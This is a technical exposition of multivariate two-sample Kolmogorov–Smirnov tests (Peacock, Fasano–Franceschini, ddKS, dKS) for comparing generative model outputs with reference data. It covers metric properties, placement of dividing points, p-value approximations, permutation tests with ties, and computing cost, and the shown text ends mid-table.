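F(z) and G(z) are the fractions of points in the two samples that are at or below z in every coordinate. This corresponds to Peacock's formula with only the sign pattern (−1, …, −1), except that z can be any point. For two distributions, F and G are their joint CDFs.

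Comparing counts in one direction is enough to separate any two different distributions. Jacobs and Phillips give a short proof for finite samples of equal size. If the samples are not identical, they have different numbers of points at some locations. Let z be the first of these locations when sorted by first coordinate, with ties broken by the second coordinate, and so on. Any other location at or below z in every coordinate would come earlier in this order, so the samples must agree there. They differ at z, so their total shares at or below z differ, and dKS is greater than zero. The same result holds for probability distributions in general.

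This makes dKS a metric. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, it doesn't depend on their order, and it obeys the triangle inequality. For example, if one model is within 0.05 of the reference distribution and a second model is within 0.05 of the first, the second is within 0.10 of the reference. The largest KS statistic over the separate variables is not a metric on joint distributions, because it is zero whenever two distributions have the same marginals, even if their joint distributions differ.

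Peacock argued for using every direction on grounds of symmetry, since the data usually give no reason to count from the lower left rather than the upper right. In the survey example, this choice changes the measured gap by a factor of three. Jacobs and Phillips reply that a robust and well-formed distance doesn't require all the directions. They add that anyone who wants the others can multiply some of the coordinates by −1 and compute dKS again, and that the extra work is tolerable when there are not too many variables.

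Like dKS, Peacock's statistic is well formed, because each of the 2^d directions gives a metric and the largest of several metrics is also a metric. Jacobs and Phillips object to the stability of the later practice of splitting space only at the data points, but they list Peacock's statistic as stable. So being a metric and being stable can't settle whether to use one direction or all of them.

In two dimensions, the Peacock statistic is at most three times dKS, a limit the survey reaches. The formula for the upper right quadrant contains three CDF terms, and the gap in each is at most dKS, because a marginal CDF is the joint CDF with the other coordinate set very high. In d dimensions, the same argument gives a factor of 2^d − 1.

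A gap one third as large takes about nine times as many points to detect, because thresholds for these tests shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Using all the directions also means the test needs a higher threshold, because a maximum over more regions is larger by chance. As a rough guide, applying a Bonferroni correction to the one-dimensional formula raises the threshold by about 17% for four tests and by about 70% for 1,024 tests, the number of directions with ten variables.

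With two or three variables, using all the directions seems the better default, because it reduces sensitivity only slightly and protects against an unlucky choice of direction. With ten variables the loss of sensitivity is still moderate, but computing dKS 1,024 times may be too slow. Some current software uses a single direction. Rolke calls the version in one package qKS, for "quick Kolmogorov–Smirnov", because it compares the joint CDFs in one direction and only at the data points.

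### Units and rotations

Like the one-dimensional KS statistic, the Peacock statistic and dKS depend only on the order of the values within each coordinate, so any strictly increasing change of scale, such as a change of units, leaves both unchanged. Jacobs and Phillips note that the coordinates don't have to be numbers, as long as their values have a definite order.

They consider this a major advantage over methods that rely on straight-line distances between points, such as maximum mean discrepancy. If one variable is a height and the other a weight, the straight-line distance between two people depends on the units, and switching from metres to centimetres gives height far more influence. People often rescale each variable to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to address this. But the rescaling depends on the data, so outliers can distort it and new data can change it.

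Reversing a scale can change dKS, but it leaves the Peacock statistic the same because it only swaps the quadrants. For instance, astronomers often record brightness as a magnitude, which is lower for brighter objects, so converting magnitudes to brightness reverses the order of the values.

Neither statistic is invariant to rotation, because the edges of every quadrant run parallel to the axes. For example, the largest quadrant gap between the two normal distributions with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8 is 0.295. Rotating the axes by 45° replaces X and Y with multiples of their sum and difference, which are uncorrelated in both distributions but have different variances. The largest gap then falls to about 0.254, so detecting it takes roughly a third more points.

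How much this matters depends on the data. Height and weight are separate quantities, and few people would want to compare distributions of a rotated mixture of them. But the axes for positions on the sky are largely conventional, so two astronomers using different coordinate systems can get different values of the Peacock statistic from the same data.

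## Where to place the dividing point

Peacock's procedure tries every combination of observed coordinates because the largest gap can occur, and in practice usually does, where there is no data point. Metchev and Grindlay (2002), in *A two-dimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for crowded field source detection*, note that the best dividing point almost always takes its x value from one data point and its y value from another. Each of a quadrant's two edges can move independently until crossing another point would narrow the gap, so the two edges need not stop at the same data point.

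Trying every combination of coordinates takes a lot of computation. In two dimensions, two samples of 100 give 40,000 possible dividing points, only 200 of which are data points. In 1987 Giovanni Fasano and Alberto Franceschini proposed checking only the data points, and most later versions of the test do the same.

Using all four quadrants partly makes up for trying fewer dividing points. In the earlier example with reference points (0, 1) and (1, 0) and model outputs (3, 3) and (4, 4), the joint CDFs differ by 1 only at locations that are not data points. With all four quadrants, the data point (0, 1) also gives a difference of 1, because both outputs and neither reference point lie to its upper right.

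### The Fasano–Franceschini statistic

Puritz and colleagues define the two-sample version for any number of variables. At a dividing point z, take the largest difference between the two samples' shares over all the orthants:

D(z) = max over all s of |A_s(z) − B_s(z)|

As before, A_s(z) and B_s(z) are the reference's and the model's shares in each orthant. The steps for n reference points and m model outputs are as follows.

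1. Place the dividing point at each reference point in turn and compute D(z). The largest value is D₁.
2. Do the same at each model output. The largest value is D₂.
3. Take the average of D₁ and D₂.
4. Multiply by √(nm/(n+m)), the same factor as in Smirnov's formula for one dimension.

The Fasano–Franceschini statistic is therefore

T = √(nm/(n+m)) · (D₁ + D₂)/2

The factor makes results from different sample sizes roughly comparable. It has no effect on a permutation test, because the sample sizes are the same in every shuffle.

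The R package by Puritz and colleagues instead prints nm(D₁ + D₂), which avoids rounding errors because it is always a whole number. In one of their examples, with samples of 50 and 75 points from the same normal distribution, the output is 1,425. Dividing by 50 × 75 gives D₁ + D₂ = 0.38, an average gap of 0.19. In another, with 40 and 42 points and both means shifted by one standard deviation, the output is 1,932, an average gap of 0.575.

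In the eight-point example, the reference points rise along one diagonal and the model's outputs fall along the other. The gaps below leave out points that lie exactly on a dividing line, as the definition requires.

| Reference point | Gap | Model output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/4 | (1, 4) | 1/4 |
| (2, 2) | 2/4 | (2, 3) | 2/4 |
| (3, 3) | 2/4 | (3, 2) | 2/4 |
| (4, 4) | 1/4 | (4, 1) | 1/4 |

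With the dividing point at (2, 2), for instance, the upper right quadrant contains two reference points and no outputs. D₁ and D₂ are both 0.5, so their average is also 0.5, and multiplying it by √(16/8) gives T = 0.707. The average equals the Peacock statistic, so in this example using only the eight data points gives the same gap as using all 16 combinations of coordinates.

### Counting the dividing point itself

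When the dividing point is a data point, a program needs a rule for counting it. If we count points on a line as lower or left, as in the earlier hand calculation, D₁ is still 0.5 but D₂ falls to 0.25, so their average is 0.375. Shared coordinates exaggerate the effect in this example by putting several points on each line. In continuous data, only the dividing point itself lies on the lines, so the rule can change D₁ by at most 1/n and D₂ by at most 1/m.

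This detail caused a discrepancy between programs. *Numerical Recipes*, a popular collection of scientific routines, includes a two-dimensional test based on Fasano and Franceschini's. Press (2005), who helped create the collection, explained that the routine put the dividing point in one quadrant arbitrarily, whereas the original algorithm put it wherever it would widen the gap most. In data without ties, the original rule is equivalent to moving the dividing point slightly in the direction that widens the gap most. Press added that the discrepancy is still evident with 50 points.

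Metchev and Grindlay had encountered the same problem when they used the routine to simulate critical values. Their values differed from Fasano and Franceschini's by a factor of about 1.15 for some small samples, but the two sets agreed for samples of 500 points or more. Either rule works if the tester uses it for both the data and the threshold. A permutation test does this automatically.

### One sample's points or both

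Using only D₁ or only D₂ would be simpler, and in one dimension it would hardly matter. Between two neighbouring reference points, the reference CDF is flat and the model's CDF never falls, so the gap is largest at one of the ends. Checking only the reference points therefore underestimates the largest gap by at most about 1/n. In two dimensions, D₁ and D₂ can differ greatly, and the result then depends on which sample supplies the dividing points.

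This asymmetry is easier to justify when the two samples have different roles. Metchev and Grindlay compared an X-ray image of a star cluster with simulated images to locate the X-ray sources. Each simulation had about 50 times as many photons as the real image, so they treated it as a stand-in for a known distribution and placed dividing points only at the real photons. Placing them at the simulated photons too would have taken about 51 times as much work. The same approach could suit a generative model whose outputs take little compute to produce, when reference data are scarce.

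Averaging D₁ and D₂ makes the statistic symmetric and gives each sample's locations equal influence, regardless of sample size. *A comparative study of host galaxy properties between Fast Radio Bursts* used the average to compare seven galaxies with groups of up to 2,286, so the seven galaxies provided the dividing points for half of the statistic.

Hagen and colleagues also used the average when they introduced ddKS in 2020, following a two-dimensional version by William Press and Saul Teukolsky. In their 2021 paper, Hagen and colleagues changed the definition to the largest gap over the points of both samples together:

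ddKS = max over all data points z of D(z)

This is the larger of D₁ and D₂, so it is never smaller than their average. Two programs that compute "ddKS" can therefore give different numbers for the same data, depending on which paper they follow.

Hagen and colleagues consider only data points as dividing points because, they say, the counts can be expected to change only there. But the counts also change when an edge of the orthant crosses a data point, which can happen while the orthant's corner is far from any data, so their formula only approximates the largest gap over all space.

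### How one extra point can double the statistic

Jacobs, Phillips and Namjoo constructed an example in which a single data point doubles the statistic. The following version has 100 reference points and 100 model outputs, all on the line y = x.

- Between 0 and 1 there are 25 outputs.
- Between 1 and 2 there are 50 reference points.
- Between 2 and 3 there are 25 outputs.
- Between 3 and 4 the other 50 points of each sample alternate.

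If the dividing point is on the line, the upper left and lower right quadrants are empty, and comparing the samples in the other two works like a one-dimensional KS test. The cumulative fraction of the outputs is 0.25 higher than that of the reference sample at position 1, 0.25 lower at position 2, and equal at position 3. The largest gap at any data point is therefore 0.25.

Suppose one of the reference points in the mixed section is moved to (2, 1), just off the line. The upper left quadrant at this point contains everything with x below 2 and y above 1, which is the middle section. This quadrant has half of the reference sample and none of the outputs, so the gap is 0.5. In general, if the middle section contains a share α of the reference sample, the statistic rises from α/2 to α.

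The versions of the statistic respond differently. The values below ignore changes of up to 0.01 from moving the point itself.

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap at reference points (D₁) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Largest gap at model outputs (D₂) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of D₁ and D₂ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Largest gap at any data point (ddKS, 2021) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Peacock statistic | 0.50 | 0.50 |
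| dKS | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging halves the jump but does not remove it. The Peacock statistic is 0.5 throughout because it checks combinations of observed coordinates, and (2, 1) is always one of these, or very close to one, even when no data point is there. dKS stays at 0.25 because it uses only the lower left quadrant, which can't isolate the middle section wherever we put the dividing point.

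Checking only one direction, and only at the data points, can be much worse. If we reverse one variable so that the line slopes downwards, the lower left quadrant of a point on the line contains only that point, so the statistic is about 1/n, or 0.01. One well-placed extra point again raises it to 0.5.

Rolke's qKS has this design when it tests data against a known distribution. Rolke expects it to be less powerful than a full search, but reports that shortcuts of this kind can do well in simulations. Rolke also describes the two-sample versions as full tests, reasoning that both CDFs are then step functions. But the largest gap between two step functions can still be away from the data, as in the example with outputs at (3, 3) and (4, 4).

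The jump can be larger with more variables. Jacobs and Phillips place the data near a plane on which the coordinates add up to 1. This plane meets the positive orthant in a triangle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A share α of the reference sample lies close to the triangle's corners, and the same share of the model's outputs lies just outside them, each with one slightly negative coordinate. The positive orthant at the origin therefore contains all of these reference points and none of the corresponding outputs. No orthant at a point on the plane can separate them as well.

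Adding a data point at the origin raises the largest gap by α(d − 1)/d. For α = 0.5, the increase is 0.25 with two variables, 0.33 with three and 0.45 with ten.

### Why there is no general guarantee

Jacobs and Phillips give a guarantee for dKS that holds for every distribution. A number of points proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to bring a sample within ε of the distribution it came from, with probability at least 1 − δ. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two such samples is then within 2ε of the distance between their distributions. The proof requires a family of regions that does not depend on the data, such as the set of all lower left orthants. It does not cover the set of orthants with a corner at a data point, because that set changes with every sample.

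The near-diagonal example shows that no similar guarantee is possible for the versions that use only data points. Suppose the arrangement is the same, except that the point (2, 1) has a probability of 1/2,000 in the reference distribution. With 1,000 points per sample, about 39% of reference samples will include that point and have a statistic near 0.5, and the other 61% will have a statistic near 0.25. No single value is within 0.1 of both, so whatever the true value is, the statistic will be more than 0.1 away from it at least 39% of the time. The same problem occurs with a million points per sample if the extra point is made rarer.

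For a fixed pair of distributions, the statistic still converges. A large enough sample will almost always include the rare point, and the statistic will stay near 0.5. For continuous distributions, it approaches the largest gap found wherever data can occur. If data can occur anywhere in the plane, as with normal distributions, the Peacock statistic has the same limit. But no single sample size is large enough for every pair of distributions.

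The changing locations also break the triangle inequality. Let R be the original reference sample, R′ the same sample with one point moved to (2, 1), and M the model's outputs. By the 2021 definition of ddKS, R′ and R are at most 0.01 apart because they differ in one point, and R and M are 0.25 apart. But R′ and M are 0.5 apart, which is more than the other two distances combined.

Hagen and colleagues state that ddKS is a metric. Their proof treats each sample as a fixed table of shares, but the rows of the table depend on which two samples we compare. The proof would work if the dividing points stayed the same for every comparison.

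### How much the choice matters in practice

The choice of dividing points doesn't affect the false-positive rate of a permutation test, which is valid for any statistic. If the dividing points are the pooled data points, they stay the same across shuffles, but if they come from one sample, the program has to choose them again after each shuffle.

The choice can reduce power, though. For points on a line, the version that checks only data points behaves like the one-dimensional KS test, so a gap of 0.25 reaches the 5% threshold at about 60 points per sample. The Peacock statistic can compare the samples on any interval of the line, which makes it equivalent to Kuiper's statistic, the sum of the largest positive and largest negative differences between the CDFs. Its threshold is higher, with a constant of 1.747 instead of 1.358, but the gap is 0.5, so about 25 points per sample are enough.

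Jacobs and Phillips call their constructions pathological. The first needs two variables that almost determine each other, and differences that cancel on either side of the middle section. Moderate scatter around the line would put some data points near (2, 1). Data on a plane are less unusual, since proportions that add up to 1 always lie on one, but the arrangement around the corners is very specific.

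For more ordinary distributions, the loss can be tiny. The two normal distributions with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8 have their largest gap, 0.295, at the origin. With 100 points in each sample, a data point usually lies within 0.1 of the origin, where the gap is only 0.002 smaller. Random variation between samples is many times larger than that.

Lopes and colleagues computed both statistics for samples of 1,024 or 2,048 simulated muon tracks. In 12 comparisons between an ideal and a slightly misaligned detector, the Fasano–Franceschini distance was 1% to 7% smaller than Peacock's. In eight comparisons between samples from the same distribution, it was 2% to 11% smaller. The average reduction was about 0.004 in both cases. If distances between samples from the same distribution shrink by as much as distances between samples from different distributions, the threshold falls along with the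 statistic and the test loses little power. This is consistent with simulations in which the two tests were about equally powerful.

In their results, the Fasano–Franceschini distance from a sample of 1,024 tracks to itself was 1/1,024 rather than zero, probably because of the rule for counting the dividing point. This makes no practical difference at this sample size, but it is another way the number can fail to behave like a distance.

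Two variables are an easy case because the data points are close together. In the earlier cube example, the gap shrinks as the dividing point moves away from the centre in any coordinate. With 200 data points in total, dividing at the best-placed one would typically give about 90% of the full gap for two variables, 71% for three and 2% for ten. The figure for ten is so low because none of the 200 points is close to the centre in every coordinate. This example is not especially contrived, so the results for muon tracks are poor evidence about data with many variables.

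The choice of dividing points matters most when the statistic serves as a measure of quality, for example to rank several generative models against the same reference sample. If each model's outputs supply some of the dividing points, one model can get a worse score because a single output happened to fall where it exposes a difference. The tester can avoid this by using the same dividing points for every model, such as a separate set of reference points chosen in advance. The triangle inequality then holds and the scores are more comparable, but the test can still miss a difference if none of the chosen points reveals it. With two or three variables and modest samples, the Peacock statistic or dKS avoids the problem entirely. Other placements, such as a grid of quantiles, mainly reduce computing time.

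## From the statistic to a p-value

The critical values of the one-dimensional test can't be reused for several variables, because the gaps that arise by chance depend on how the variables are related. Suppose a tester computes the Fasano–Franceschini statistic for two uncorrelated variables, with 100 points per sample, but uses the 5% threshold from the one-dimensional table. A formula given below implies that the test would reject a perfect model about 12% of the time, and that this rate would approach 19% as the samples grow.

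### Formulas fitted to simulations

Peacock dealt with this by simulating many pairs of samples and fitting a curve to the results. Smole, Micic and Mitrašinović (2025), in *Stealing galaxies from galaxy clusters*, restate the procedure. For samples of n and m points, let N = nm/(n+m), which is half the sample size when the two are equal. The first step corrects the Peacock statistic D for sample size, and the second gives the p-value:

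Z = √N·D / (1 − 0.53·N^(−0.45))

p ≈ 2·exp(−2(Z − 0.5)²)

The approximation is meant for √N of at least 10, which for two equal samples means at least 200 points in each. Peacock argued that the resulting p-value might be too large by a factor of at most 1.5, and generally no more than 1.1.

A comparison can easily fall outside this range, because N can never exceed the size of the smaller sample. Smole and colleagues used the test to compare simulated groups of galaxies. Their largest comparison, 32,983 groups against 49, has a √N of only 7.0. The one they call inconclusive, 23 groups against 26, has a √N of 3.5.

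Peacock's formula has no term for correlation, but for this statistic the omission causes only a limited error. The formula gives a critical value of Z = 1.858 at p = 0.05. In the extreme case where all the points lie on a line, the Peacock statistic is equivalent to Kuiper's and the correct critical value is 1.747, only 6% lower. At that value, Peacock's formula gives p = 0.089 instead of 0.05. This is too large by a factor of 1.8, slightly more than Peacock allowed for, but the error makes the test conservative.

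The Fasano–Franceschini statistic is more sensitive to correlation, since it behaves like the ordinary KS statistic when the data lie on a line. Fasano and Franceschini therefore simulated it for various two- and three-dimensional distributions and tabulated critical values by sample size and correlation coefficient. They found nearly identical results for distributions with the same correlation and called the test "sufficiently distribution-free for any practical purposes".

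Press and the other creators of *Numerical Recipes* later fitted a formula to the two-dimensional tables:

p ≈ Q( √N·D / [1 + √(1 − r²)·(0.25 − 0.75/√N)] )

D is the average of D₁ and D₂, r is the correlation coefficient, and Q(λ) is Smirnov's series from the one-dimensional test, with first term 2·exp(−2λ²). When r is 1 or −1, the square root is zero and the formula is the same as in one dimension. The sign of r doesn't matter because the statistic uses all four quadrants.

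The formula is accurate enough when N is above about 20 (40 points in each of two equal samples) and the p-value is below about 0.2. A larger p-value still supports a decision not to reject, but its exact value is unreliable. In an example from a 2021 paper on an earlier version of Puritz and colleagues' R package, two samples of 100 points from the same distribution have D = 0.105 and the formula gives p = 0.79, which we should read only as "above 0.2".

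### A worked p-value

Suppose there are 100 points in each sample, D is 0.22 and r is 0.6.

1. N = 100 × 100/200 = 50, so √N = 7.071 and √N·D = 1.556.
2. √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, and 0.25 − 0.75/7.071 = 0.144, so the denominator is 1 + 0.8 × 0.144 = 1.115.
3. λ = 1.556/1.115 = 1.395.
4. p = 2·exp(−2 × 1.395²) = 0.041. The later terms of the series are negligible.

The same gap gives quite different p-values at other correlations.

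| Correlation r | p-value for D = 0.22 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.028 |
| 1 (the one-dimensional formula) | 0.016 |

The rule for counting the dividing point also affects the p-value. With 100 points per sample, the *Numerical Recipes* rule that Press later corrected can lower D by 0.01. At D = 0.21 the p-value is 0.058, so the counting rule alone can change whether the test rejects.

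Two samples also have two correlations, which can differ. If one sample has r = 0.8 and the other r = −0.8, the pooled data have a correlation near zero, while each sample alone has r² = 0.64. For D = 0.2 and 100 points per sample, r = 0 gives p = 0.094 and r = 0.8 gives p = 0.067. The formula assumes the null hypothesis, under which the correlations are equal, so it provides no principled way to choose which value of r to use when they differ.

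A more serious weakness is that r measures only linear dependence. If y is the absolute value of x and x is symmetric around zero, the points form a V and r is zero, so the formula treats the variables as independent.

One application suggests that the formula can be inaccurate on realistic data. Qi, Hu and Wu (2024), in *Are Made and Missed Different?*, compared where basketball players made and missed shots. To check false-positive rates, they simulated shots from the patterns of two professional players, one who shot mostly from near the basket and one who also shot from the three-point line. For each player, they tested 485 pairs of samples simulated from the same pattern.

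At the 5% level, about 24 tests in each set of 485 should reject. The two-dimensional KS test with the Press formula rejected in 52 cases in one set and 55 in the other, a rate of about 11%. The excess is large in both sets, although the tests were not fully independent because Qi and colleagues drew the pairs from only 100 simulated samples per player. Recording each shot by distance and angle from the basket lowered the counts to 36 and 52. The excess may arise because shots cluster under the basket and along an arc, a pattern that the correlation coefficient r doesn't capture, but the results don't rule out other causes, such as the counting rule.

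### Permutation tests and ties

A permutation test needs no fitted formula and works in any number of dimensions. Puritz and colleagues use one in their R package, and note that they know of no published results on the exact distribution of the Fasano–Franceschini statistic. If T is the statistic with the real labels and M is the number of times the test pools the points and shuffles their labels, the p-value is

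p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic of at least T) / (1 + M)

The added 1s count the real labelling, which under the null hypothesis is one more random labelling. Leaving them out makes the test reject too often. With ten shuffles, for example, the p-value would be zero whenever no shuffle reached T. Without ties, this happens with probability 1/11 under the null hypothesis, so a test at the 5% level would have a false-positive rate of about 9%.

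With M shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + M), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles. If it is one of 20 tests with a Bonferroni correction, the level is 0.0025 and it needs at least 399. More shuffles also make the p-value less noisy. If the p-value from all possible labellings is 0.05, the standard error of an estimate is about 0.022 with 100 shuffles and about 0.002 with 10,000.

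Ties are a bigger problem for these statistics than for many others because these statistics are built from counts. With ten points in each sample, every gap is a multiple of 0.1, so many labellings have the same statistic. The formula counts labellings that tie with T as at least as large as T, which raises the p-value.

Ties become more common as the number of dimensions grows. Ten variables give 1,024 orthants around each dividing point, but two samples of ten contain only 19 other points to fill them. With enough variables, every point is alone in its orthant. Every labelling then has a largest gap of 0.1, so every p-value is 1 and the test never rejects the null hypothesis.

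Puritz and colleagues measured the effect with samples of ten points from standard normal distributions, using 100 shuffles per test and 100,000 simulated tests for each number of dimensions. The false-positive rate fell sharply as the number of dimensions grew. A test whose false-positive rate is far below its nominal level is too conservative and will usually miss real differences too.

Their package corrects for this by counting only a random fraction of the ties. If U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the corrected p-value is

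p′ = [number of shuffles above T + U·(1 + number of shuffles equal to T)] / (1 + M)

Suppose that 12 of 999 shuffles give a statistic above T and another 30 give one equal to T. The usual p-value is 43/1,000, or 0.043. The corrected p-value is between 0.012 and 0.043, depending on U. When no shuffle reaches T, it can be smaller than 1/(1 + M).

This correction makes the false-positive rate exactly 5%, however many ties there are, but it doesn't recover the information lost to ties. If every shuffle ties with the real data, p′ equals U, and the test rejects 5% of the time whether or not the distributions differ.

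Puritz and colleagues argue that the added randomness is not a problem in itself, since the shuffles are already random. But the randomness from the shuffles fades as M grows, while the randomness from U remains as long as there are ties. Two people with the same data can therefore reach different decisions, even with a million shuffles each. With many variables, it may be better to break ties with a second statistic computed from the data instead of U, such as the average gap over all dividing points. A permutation test remains valid with this combination.

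### Multiplying probabilities across orthants

Hagen and colleagues proposed an analytical formula for ddKS in 2021 that needs neither shuffles nor a correlation coefficient. Under the null hypothesis, each data point from either sample has the same probability λ of falling in a given orthant at a given dividing point, so each sample's count in that orthant follows a binomial distribution. Hagen and colleagues estimate λ as (c + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of reference points and c is the number of those in the orthant. This estimate is above zero even when c = 0.

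From this they calculate the probability that the two samples' shares A and B of the orthant differ by no more than the observed statistic D. They then multiply these probabilities over all the orthants at all the dividing points:

p = 1 − ∏ P(|A − B| ≤ D)

The gaps are far from independent, so multiplying their probabilities does not give the correct probability that all of them are small. The upper right quadrants at two neighbouring dividing points contain almost the same data, so if one gap is small, the other usually is too. This makes the true probability higher than the product, and the p-value from the formula is therefore too large. In large samples the gaps are approximately normal, and a theorem by Šidák guarantees that for normal variables the product is never higher than the true probability.

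We can measure the error on data that lie along a diagonal, where ddKS reduces to the ordinary KS statistic, so the correct p-value is known. With 50 points in each sample, a gap of 0.28 has an exact p-value of 0.039. Only two orthants at each dividing point contain other data. Multiplying over these two orthants at all 100 points gives a p-value of about 0.23, and multiplying over the points of only one sample gives about 0.12. A test based on either version would reject a perfect model about 1% of the time or less.

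Hagen and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on this kind of data, with three variables and 50 points per sample. At the 5% level, their 95% confidence interval for the rate was 2.8% to 5.2%, which is much better than the calculation suggests. The middle of the interval, 4.0%, is very close to the 3.9% that an exact one-dimensional test would have at this sample size. Their software may therefore calculate something different from the printed formula.

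They also found that the formula's p-values closely followed those from permutation tests as the sample size grew, and they concluded that the formula is accurate for general use. Jacobs and Phillips call it arguably the most faithful finite-sample approximation for this family of statistics. But the interval comes from a single sample size and from data that are effectively one-dimensional, with six of the eight orthants nearly empty, so it gives little evidence about data that fill the space. Until someone tests the formula more widely, a permutation test is the safer choice.

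### A guaranteed threshold for dKS

Jacobs and Phillips take a different approach for dKS, which uses only one orthant direction. They derive a threshold that the statistic exceeds with probability at most δ under the null hypothesis, for any distribution. For two variables and n points in each sample, it is

ε = √(4·ln(2n)·ln(1/δ)/n)

The derivation extends the one-dimensional checkpoint argument. It bounds the chance of a large error at each point of a grid, adds up these chances, and allows for the distance between grid points. The final formula uses a simplification that requires a minimum sample size, about 520 points for δ = 0.05.

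For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(20,000) is 9.90 and ln(20) is 3.00, so

ε = √(4 × 9.90 × 3.00/10,000) = 0.109

The corresponding one-dimensional threshold is 0.019, whether we use Smirnov's limit or the version with a small-sample correction in *Statistical Description of Data* (2007), a chapter of *Numerical Recipes*. Adding a second variable inevitably raises the threshold somewhat, but most of this increase comes from the method of proof.

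dKS is never smaller than the KS statistic of either variable and never larger than the Peacock statistic. Its true 5% threshold must therefore lie between the thresholds of those two statistics, which the first two columns below give approximately.

| Points per sample | One-dimensional KS | Peacock's formula | Guaranteed dKS threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.302 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.109 |
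| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0026 | 0.0132 |

At 10,000 points, the guaranteed threshold is four to six times as high as it needs to be. If the largest difference between the joint CDFs of the model and the reference is 0.05, a well-calibrated test would have a 50% chance of detecting it with fewer than 3,000 points per sample. But the guaranteed threshold doesn't fall to 0.05 until there are about 56,000 points per sample.

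Part of the looseness is avoidable. Adding up the error probabilities gives a sum of two logarithms, one for the number of grid points and one for δ, but the formula contains their product. A more direct argument covers all 4n² combinations of observed coordinates. For any one combination, the probability that a random relabelling gives a gap above t is at most about 2·exp(−nt²), so the probability of such a gap anywhere is at most about 8n²·exp(−nt²). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives t = 0.048 for n = 10,000, less than half of 0.109. Jacobs and Phillips also give a bound without the ln(2n) term, but its constant is so large that it improves on the first bound only when n exceeds 10^478.

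With more variables the threshold rises further. At n = 10,000 their formulas give 0.136 for three variables and 0.157 for four.

### The power curves do not fit the threshold

Jacobs and Phillips tested the power of the threshold in two dimensions. The reference distribution was uniform over a square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. The alternative replaced a share α of that distribution with a normal distribution at the centre, with variance 0.1 in each coordinate. They ran 100 trials at each setting and compared the results with those of a permutation test on dKS.

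They report that the two methods rejected about equally often at each sample size, and that with α = 0.01 the threshold test needed about 700,000 points per sample to reject in every trial.

These results are hard to reconcile with the formula. At n = 700,000 the threshold is 0.0156. But replacing 1% of a distribution can't change the probability of any region by more than 0.01, and here the largest gap between the true CDFs is about 0.0033. Chance fluctuations are too small to raise the statistic to the threshold. In a separate experiment with identical distributions and about a million points, Jacobs and Phillips found an average statistic below 0.002, whereas the threshold at that size is 0.013.

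| Share replaced (α) | Largest true gap | Points per sample at which the threshold falls to this gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.033 | 140,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.0098 | 1.9 million |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 20 million |

For α = 0.01, the formula requires nearly 30 times as many points as the experiment reportedly used. A calibrated threshold would fall to the size of the true gap at somewhere between 340,000 and 640,000 points, which is much closer to the reported result. The discrepancy may arise because the experiment used a lower threshold than the published one. Whatever the reason, the power curves are poor evidence of how the published threshold performs.

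The threshold's guarantee is still useful when n is very large and a permutation test would take too long, because the tester computes the statistic only once, but the test loses a lot of power. Permutation tests can also control false positives exactly. Jacobs and Phillips point out that Bickel's permutation test requires an exponentially large number of computations, but a random selection of shuffles with the (1 + count)/(1 + M) formula has the same guarantee, even with only 100 shuffles.

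### Testing the reference against itself

If the reference is a simulator that can produce as much data as needed, the tester can estimate the null distribution by repeatedly drawing two independent samples from the simulator and computing the statistic for each pair. The threshold for the model is the value that only 5% of these statistics exceed. Grossi and colleagues recommend this method when checking a fast generator against a slower, trusted one.

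The samples must have the same sizes as in the real comparison, and the code must use the same rules for dividing points and ties. The p-value is again (1 + count)/(1 + M), where M is now the number of reference pairs and count is the number of those pairs with a statistic at least as large as the model's. This is valid in any dimension because a perfect model's comparison with the reference is one more pair from the same distribution. Ties can still make the test reject too rarely, and the same random correction applies.

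The threshold depends only on the reference and the sample sizes, so the tester can compute it once and use it for every model. A permutation test pools each model's outputs with the reference data, so it needs new shuffles for each model. A threshold computed from 1,000 reference pairs typically has a false-positive rate within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%, or within about 0.2 points with 10,000 pairs.

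This method needs a lot of data. For samples of 10,000 points, a thousand independent pairs require 20 million points from the simulator, which can take too long if the simulator is slow. As a compromise, Grossi and colleagues suggest generating as much reference data as is practical and then resampling from it. When the reference is a fixed collection of real data, resampling is the only option. Resampled pairs share many points, so they are not independent and the threshold is only approximate. The permutation test avoids this approximation for a single comparison with a fixed reference sample.

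## The cost of computing the statistic as dimensions are added

A permutation test or a set of reference pairs requires computing the statistic hundreds or thousands of times, so the time each computation takes largely determines which tests are practical. That time depends on how many dividing points a program checks, how many orthants it examines at each one, and how long it takes to count the points in them. Each added variable can increase all three, but by very different amounts. Below, N is the total number of points in both samples.

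### Counting at every location

The simplest program for the Peacock statistic checks which orthant each data point is in, for every dividing point. Two variables give N² dividing points with N checks at each, or N³ checks in total. With d variables, the total is N^(d+1).

Most of this work is repetition, because neighbouring dividing points have almost the same counts. Xiao (2017), in *A fast algorithm for two-dimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov two sample tests*, reduces the work by a factor of about N. Jacobs and Phillips explain that the algorithm does this by updating counts instead of starting again. In the plane, the program holds the vertical dividing line still and raises the horizontal one past one data point at a time. Each point it passes moves from an upper quadrant to the lower quadrant on the same side, so only two counts change. One sweep takes N steps, and the vertical line has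 N positions, so the total is N² steps. With d variables, the program holds d − 1 coordinates still and sweeps the last, which takes N^d steps in total. The result is still exact. Xiao's R package, documented in *Peacock.test-package* (Xiao, 2016), covers only two and three variables.

The Fasano–Franceschini statistic and ddKS use only N dividing points. A program that checks every data point against each of the 2^d orthants at every dividing point takes 2^d·N² steps.

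The table gives approximate numbers of steps for 1,000 points in each sample, so N = 2,000. The last column is for images of 28 × 28 pixels, with each pixel as a variable.

| Method | Steps | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacock, recounting everywhere | N^(d+1) | 8 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10³⁶ | 10^2591 |
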